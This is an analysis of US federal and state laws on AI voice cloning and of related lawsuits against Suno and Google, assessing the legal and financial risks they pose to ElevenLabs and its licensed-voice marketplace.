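The United States has no general federal law against copying a voice. The NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness, but Congress does not appear to have passed it. Federal regulators decided in February 2024 that the existing law on robocalls covers AI voices. Companies that use voice agents for such calls generally need the recipient's prior consent, and can owe $500 to $1,500 per illegal call.

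States have gone further, and their laws affect a company like ElevenLabs in different ways.

| State | What the law does | Why it matters to a voice company |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | The ELVIS Act (2024) protects a person's voice, including imitations | It can reach makers of tools whose main purpose is unauthorised copying |
| California | Laws in force since 2025 limit vague contracts for digital copies and protect dead performers | Old recording contracts may not permit cloning |
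| New York | A similar contract law took effect in 2025 | The same problem arises with old contracts |
| Illinois | A 2025 change extended publicity rights to digital copies | It adds to the state's biometric law |

ElevenLabs can argue that its software has many lawful uses and that copying people without permission is not its main purpose. So (2026) reported in November, in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*, that the owners of Elvis Presley's rights are testing the Tennessee law against Suno. They and the owners of Eminem's music rights have sued separately in California and want hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*.

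A case against Google is closer to ElevenLabs' core business. The former radio host David Greene says an AI voice in Google's NotebookLM copies his. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a California judge refused to throw out the suit. Google has said it based the voice on a paid actor. If Greene wins anyway, paying the speaker behind an AI voice won't fully protect a company when the voice sounds like someone else's. That would matter to ElevenLabs, which offers thousands of voices.

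### Who bears the cost of the rules

The sums at stake look manageable for a company worth $22 billion. Even paying $250 million in Illinois would take only about 1% of that valuation, although it would equal half of what ElevenLabs first raised in February. An order to withdraw its main models would be far worse. Three months without them could put up to $175 million of revenue at risk at the current ARR, and some customers would switch to a rival permanently. Such an order seems unlikely, but IPO investors would want to pay less for the shares while it remained possible.

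Strict rules may also help ElevenLabs. A small start-up will find it harder to pay for watermarking, lawyers and licences, and a bank may not want to use an open-weight model if nobody takes responsibility for its training data. ElevenLabs already sells the use of voices with permission through its Iconic Marketplace, which opened in November 2025. Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing must approve commercial uses of their voices, and the company shares revenue with the owners. The advantage is weaker against Google and Microsoft, which can also afford these measures.

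Licensing a voice can also be cheap. At a hypothetical rate of 3 cents per 1,000 characters, a ten-hour audiobook of 500,000 characters would earn the voice's owner $15. The Illinois plaintiffs put the cost of a human narrator at $250 to $400 per finished hour, or $2,500 to $4,000 for the same book. An owner whose voice is used for hundreds of books might still do well, but for most narrators the payments would not replace the lost work, so the marketplace is unlikely to stop the lawsuits.

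The marketplace licences cover the voices that customers choose, but ElevenLabs may have trained a model on other people's voices. The plaintiffs cite the marketplace as evidence that the company knew how to ask for consent. For music, ElevenLabs can tell customers that it licensed the training data. Until it can say the same about its speech models, which bring in far more revenue, stricter rules are as likely to hurt its share price as to help it.
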